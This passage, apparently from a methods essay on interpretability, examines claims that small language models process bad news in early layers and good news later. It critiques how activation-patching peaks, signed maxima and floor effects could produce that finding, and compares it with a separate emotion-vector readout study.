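Liang and colleagues took one activation per turn and compared conversations at the same turn number. The spread grew faster in successful conversations than in failed ones for all six combinations of task and model, although the difference was not significant for two of them. They don't report how much aligning by turn number changed the results. There may also be a selection effect, because only long conversations reach the later turns, and long conversations are more likely to be failures.

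For single prompts, the effect of length depends on how the probe combines token scores. If it averages them, and they vary independently around the same mean, the score of a prompt with four times as many tokens will have half the standard deviation. Severe prompts could then appear more uniform just because they were longer. The real reduction would usually be smaller, because neighbouring tokens share context and their scores are therefore not independent. A probe that takes the maximum instead tends to give longer prompts scores closer to the ceiling.

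If the severe prompts are longer than the mild ones, their scores may vary less because each is averaged over more tokens. Shifting the mild mean would leave the mild spread wide, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model represents severe distress more uniformly. Comparing prompts of equal length would prevent this mistake. A researcher could also add neutral sentences to the mild prompts and see whether their scores become more alike.

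## A reported asymmetry between good and bad news, examined

The distress scores are invented, but researchers do publish claims of the same form. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, reported that three small language models process bad news in their early layers and good news much later. The peaks for bad news were also closer together than those for good news. The readout is a layer index, which cannot go below 0, and the bad-news peaks are nearer that floor.

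### The prompts and the score

Venkatesh wrote 100 good-news prompts and 100 bad-news prompts about academia, careers and personal life. Each good-news prompt shared a neutral baseline with a bad-news prompt. In one set, the speaker has been accepted into a PhD program, rejected from it, or, in the neutral baseline, sent an email about it.

The score compares two lists of words that the model might produce next. The positive list has ten words, such as "congratulations", "happy" and "proud". The negative list is "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry". The score is

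average log-probability of the positive words − average log-probability of the negative words

Five of the six words on the negative list are neutral, so a low score may mean the reply is flat rather than sad. The table shows how the score changes from the neutral baseline to the prompt with news, and the text below explains its last two rows.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
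| Number of layers | 16 | 28 | 36 |
| Mean change, good news | +2.66 | +4.79 | +6.27 |
| Mean change, bad news | −3.39 | −3.97 | −9.45 |
| Good-news prompts that raised the score | 79% | 92% | 89% |
| Bad-news prompts that lowered the score | 88% | 86% | 95% |
| Flip rate | 69% | 80% | 85% |
| Chance that good news peaks later | 78% | 81% | 75% |

### Where the peaks fell

Venkatesh used activation patching to locate the processing, copying the residual stream from the prompt with news into the run on the neutral prompt, one layer at a time. The patch effect is the resulting change in score, and the prompt's top layer is the layer with the largest effect.

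Good news peaked at 53% to 66% of the models' depth and bad news at 14% to 27%. A Mann-Whitney test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁹ in each model. Dividing the test statistic by the number of possible pairs gives the AUC, shown in the last row of the table. The AUC is well above 50%, but the two distributions still overlap a good deal.

This test checks which condition tends to peak later, not how widely each condition's peaks are spread across layers. The claim about spread rests on a plot of the individual prompts, in which Venkatesh saw "diffuse positive processing" and sharply localised negative processing. But peaks can be spread out across prompts without processing being diffuse within any one prompt. If each good-news prompt had its whole effect in a single layer, and that layer varied from prompt to prompt, the plot would look just as spread out.

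Venkatesh also correlated the size of each prompt's peak effect with its change in score. For bad news the rank correlations were between −0.49 and −0.68, so prompts with larger peaks tended to lower the score more. For good news they were between 0.11 and 0.37. Venkatesh concluded that a single dominant layer drives the response to bad news. The correlation alone is not enough to show this, because if every layer's effect were half of the total change in score, the peak would predict the change perfectly even though no layer stood out.

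An earlier blog post by Venkatesh, *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?* (2026), reported a similar experiment with half as many prompts on two of the models. Bad news peaked at about 16% of depth in the Llama model and 22% in the larger Qwen model, and good news at about 50% and 45%. Bad news peaked before good news in both experiments, but good news in the larger Qwen model peaked at least 8 percentage points deeper in the second. Venkatesh also mapped the effects of individual attention heads for two prompts. Good news in Llama depended on a few heads, while bad news in Qwen involved many heads across several layers, which is the opposite of the later claim. Venkatesh warns that these are single examples, and they come from different models.

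### The checks in the paper

The flip test was meant to rule out the possibility that the models respond only to the topic. A pair passes if the good news raises the score and the bad news lowers it. Venkatesh compared the pass rates with a chance level of 50%, which is too high. A model that responded only to the topic would move both scores in the same direction and never pass, and if the two scores changed randomly and independently, 25% of pairs would pass. The models therefore beat chance by more than the paper claims.

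However, the test adds little to the separate accuracies. If success on good news were independent of success on bad news, the flip rates would be 70%, 79% and 85%, almost exactly what Venkatesh found. A model that only reacted to the words "accepted" and "rejected" would also pass. The topic also changes in at least one set, where the baseline is about a hiking trail and the bad news is about regaining lost weight. Most importantly for the claim about depth, the test uses only the models' outputs and no patching.

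Venkatesh also tried two other pairs of word lists. The average changes kept their signs, and the rank correlations between lists were between 0.47 and 0.87. The size of the response was less stable. For bad news in the larger Qwen model, the average change was −9.2 with the original lists and −20.2 with one of the alternatives. This check also covered the scores but not the top layers, so it is unknown whether the peaks depend on the choice of words.

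The separate domains provide a check on the peaks. Good news peaked later than bad news in academic and personal prompts in all three models, with p-values below 0.0001. The evidence from career prompts was weaker, with p-values of 0.032, 0.0017 and 0.069. The main text describes the difference as significant in every domain and model, but 0.069 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Venkatesh suggests that career prompts use more formal and hedged language.

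Venkatesh warns that ceiling effects could distort the score, because a model that strongly favours one word could inflate the gap, but reports no separate check for them. An ordinary probability ceiling is unlikely to be the problem. Each log-probability is a word's logit minus a quantity shared by every word, which cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. The score is therefore a difference between average logits, which the softmax doesn't flatten. One word can still dominate the score, though. If the logit of "congratulations" rises by 10 and those of the other nine positive words stay the same, the positive average rises by 1, and so does the score.

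### What the floor at layer 0 could do

The layer index has a floor, so a low average limits how far values can spread. Suppose the average top layer in the 16-layer Llama model is 2.5 for bad news and 8.5 for good news, or about 16% and 53% of depth. On a scale from 0 to 15, the Bhatia–Davis limit on the standard deviation is 5.6 for bad news and 7.4 for good news, so with the floor as the only constraint, bad news could still be nearly as spread out as good news.

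The limit is much tighter if the peaks are distributed symmetrically around their average. The bad-news peaks must then lie between 0 and 5, with a standard deviation of at most 2.5, while the good-news peaks can lie anywhere from 2 to 15, with a standard deviation of up to 6.5. The smaller range available to the bad-news peaks could explain some of the difference in the plot, but Venkatesh does not report the standard deviations, so it is hard to say how much.

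A peak at layer 0 is a true value, because there is no earlier layer, so a censored model would not be a suitable correction. If bad news really does peak early, the tight packing is a fact about the network, but it follows partly from the early peaks and is not an independent finding.

### A maximum that depends on the sign

The way the paper handles negative patch effects could also produce both the early peaks and the tight packing. This possibility is inferred from the paper's definitions, and neither Venkatesh nor the later work discussed below raises it. Patching in good news should usually raise the score and patching in bad news should usually lower it, so most of the effects of bad news should be negative. The paper defines the top layer as the one with the maximum patch effect but does not say whether Venkatesh took absolute values first.

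Suppose good news has effects of 0, 1, 3 and 2 at four successive layers, and bad news has equal and opposite effects of 0, −1, −3 and −2. Both effects are strongest at the third layer, but the largest number for bad news is the 0 at the first layer. A program that looked for the largest number would therefore report that bad news peaks earlier than good news.

The same mistake would also narrow the spread. The next table adds two more prompts with different profiles and numbers the layers from 0.

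| Effects of good news | Peak | Effects of bad news | Largest number | Strongest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 2, 1 | layer 1 | 0, −3, −2, −1 | layer 0 | layer 1 |
| 0, 1, 3, 2 | layer 2 | 0, −1, −3, −2 | layer 0 | layer 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | layer 3 | 0, −1, −2, −3 | layer 0 | layer 3 |

The good-news peaks are spread over three layers, while the largest numbers for bad news are all at layer 0. The strongest effects of bad news are as spread out as those of good news.

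An effect of 0 at the start is realistic. Venkatesh patched the stream as it entered each layer, so a patch at layer 0 replaces vectors that no layer has processed yet. If a token is the same in both prompts, its vector is also the same at that point, so replacing it changes nothing.

This depends on patching one token at a time. If a patch replaced the vectors of all tokens at once, every later step would work from the prompt with news. The output would then be practically the same whichever layer was patched, and there would be no meaningful peak. The appendix shows effects for single tokens, but the paper does not explain how Venkatesh combined them into one top layer per prompt.

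The signed maximum does not fully explain the reported figures. In the Llama model, 12% of the bad-news prompts failed to lower the score. If those prompts peaked at 53% of depth and all the others at layer 0, the average peak would be at about 6% of depth, but the lowest figure reported for bad news is 14%. The signed maximum could produce that figure only if the effects in the first several layers fluctuated around zero, so that the largest value was often a small positive one at, say, layer 3.

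### Clues in the paper

Some details suggest that Venkatesh used absolute values. The paper calls the size of the peak effect its "magnitude", and the correlations for bad news are negative, as expected if larger falls in the score came with larger absolute peaks. But a program could also have found the largest signed number first and then taken its magnitude. In that case, a prompt with larger effects throughout would still tend to have a larger recorded peak, so the correlations could also be negative.

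The heatmaps seem to contradict the paper's conclusion. Venkatesh explains that bright cells show larger positive effects and dark cells show smaller or negative ones, then describes the bad-news maps as showing stronger activity in the bottom layers. If "activity" means bright cells, those are where patching in bad news raised the score or lowered it least. If it means dark cells, the maps support the conclusion.

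The steering results are also ambiguous. For each condition, Venkatesh took the last token's activations at the median top layer and averaged the difference between prompts with news and their baselines over 50 random pairs. Venkatesh then scaled this direction to length 1 and added it, at strengths from −20 to 20, to the last token of 50 neutral prompts, such as one about borrowing a library book.

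The good-news direction worked as expected. At a strength of 10, it raised the score for 100%, 100% and 92% of prompts in the three models, by an average of 4.43, 3.07 and 1.13. At −10, it lowered the score for 70%, 82% and 84%. The bad-news direction had a strongly reversed effect in Llama and a weak, fairly flat effect in the two Qwen models, though Venkatesh describes the early bad-news signal as "predictably steerable".

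A signed maximum could explain the failure if it selected a layer where patching did little, since that layer would be a poor place to steer. But steering at the last token could also fail even if bad news does have its strongest effect in the early layers, at an earlier token. In those layers, the last token may not yet have received much information from the word that carries the news. The average difference at the last token would then be small and noisy, and scaling it to length 1 would magnify the noise.

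The program's code would settle the matter, but the paper does not link to any. Venkatesh's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the paper, which appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, and links to its text but not to any code. The conference's page for *Negative Before Positive* has only the abstract, and searches found no public repository. The asymmetry may well be real, but the paper does not establish whether the early peaks it reports are the layers where bad news matters most or those where it matters least.

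### A readout that found a different order

In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) studied a related question with a different method and found a different order. The study covered all three sizes of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), each in base and instruction-tuned versions. Venkatesh had tested only tuned models and left open whether base models behave the same way.

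Hollowell constructed a vector for each of 171 emotions from 205,200 short stories written by a Claude model. Each vector was the average activation on stories about one emotion minus the average on all the stories, with directions common in neutral text removed. Hollowell then applied Gemma's final normalisation and output matrix to the vector, as if it had come from the last layer. This gives a score to each of the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the readout is the rank of the emotion's own word. A rank near 1 means the vector strongly promotes the word, and a random vector gives a rank of about 128,000.

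Of the single-token words, 137 had human valence ratings, 50 of them positive and 87 negative. The table gives the range of each median rank across models.

| | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Rank after the first layer, 2B and 9B models | 1,000–1,900 | 6,700–11,300 |
| Layer where the rank falls below 10,000, 27B models | 21–22 | 23 |
| Rank at the final layer, all six models | 18–42 | 13–25 |

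In both base and tuned models, positive words were ahead early and negative words were ahead at the end, roughly the reverse of Venkatesh's order.

Common words could have an early advantage whatever their valence, so Hollowell checked for word frequency in three ways. The positive and negative words did not differ detectably in frequency. In the four smaller models, the early advantage of positive words kept its direction when Hollowell adjusted for frequency and in frequency-matched subsets. In the 27B models, neither group was readable after the first layer, and the adjusted difference there favoured negative words (p = 0.079 in the base model and 0.026 in the tuned one). At the final layer, the adjusted comparison favoured negative words in all six models, significantly in three. Hollowell did not apply these checks where the 27B models' words first become readable, and describes the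 whole analysis as exploratory.

Ranks also have a floor, at 1. Negative words lead by at most 29 places in the late layers, while positive words lead by at least 4,800 in the early layers, but places near the top of the list are not comparable with places thousands of ranks down. The two leads are much closer in size on a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale doesn't change the order of the two medians at a given layer.

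### Why the two results need not conflict

Patching changes an activation and then runs all the remaining layers, whereas Hollowell's readout skips those layers. An early activation can therefore have a large effect on the output while it is still in a form that the output matrix cannot read. This is likely in the 27B models, because valence is detectable in their token embeddings but the emotion words become readable only halfway through the network. A word may also be readable from an activation that later layers don't use. Hollowell did not steer the models or measure their behaviour, and cautions that the readout does not show whether the models use these representations.

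The two studies also measured different things. Venkatesh looked for the layer with the largest effect, and Hollowell compared how readable the words were at each layer. Both positive and negative words were far more readable at the final layer than at the first, so a search for the most readable layer would have picked a late one for both. Venkatesh's prompts mostly describe outcomes without naming an emotion, while Hollowell measured the readability of the emotion words themselves, averaged over long stretches of a story.

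For these reasons, Hollowell's order is not evidence that Venkatesh's is wrong. Hollowell likewise leaves the direction of any causal asymmetry in Gemma 2 for a patching study to determine.

### What would decide it

Rerunning Venkatesh's experiment would need only small open models and the prompts. The table below lists four tests that could distinguish a signed maximum from a real early peak, with predictions inferred from the arithmetic above. No published study appears to have run these tests.

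| Test | If the program took signed maxima of mirror-image profiles | If bad news has its strongest effect early |
|---|---|---|
| Find each peak from absolute values | Bad-news peaks move to the middle and late layers | Bad-news peaks stay early |
| Swap the two word lists and run the original program again | Good news now peaks early and bad news late | The peaks do not move, provided the program used absolute values |
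| Divide each patch effect by the prompt's total change in score | The good and bad profiles have the same shape | The bad-news profile reaches its maximum earlier |
| Steer with the bad-news direction at every layer, at the token that carries the news | The score falls most in the middle and late layers | The score falls most in the early layers |

The third test makes the effects of both conditions mostly positive, so it no longer matters whether the program takes absolute values. The test becomes unstable for prompts whose total change is close to zero, and a researcher would have to exclude those using a rule fixed in advance. In all four tests, the researcher should also state how they combine the effects for single tokens into one value per layer.

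Even if the early peaks are not an artefact, the claim about diffuse and localised processing needs its own measurement. For each prompt, a researcher could count the layers whose absolute effect is at least half the maximum. This width describes processing within a single prompt, which the spread of peaks across prompts does not. The floor at layer 0 can affect the width too, because a profile that peaks there can extend only towards later layers. Comparing only the part of each profile after its peak would reduce this effect, as long as the peaks are not close to the last layer.
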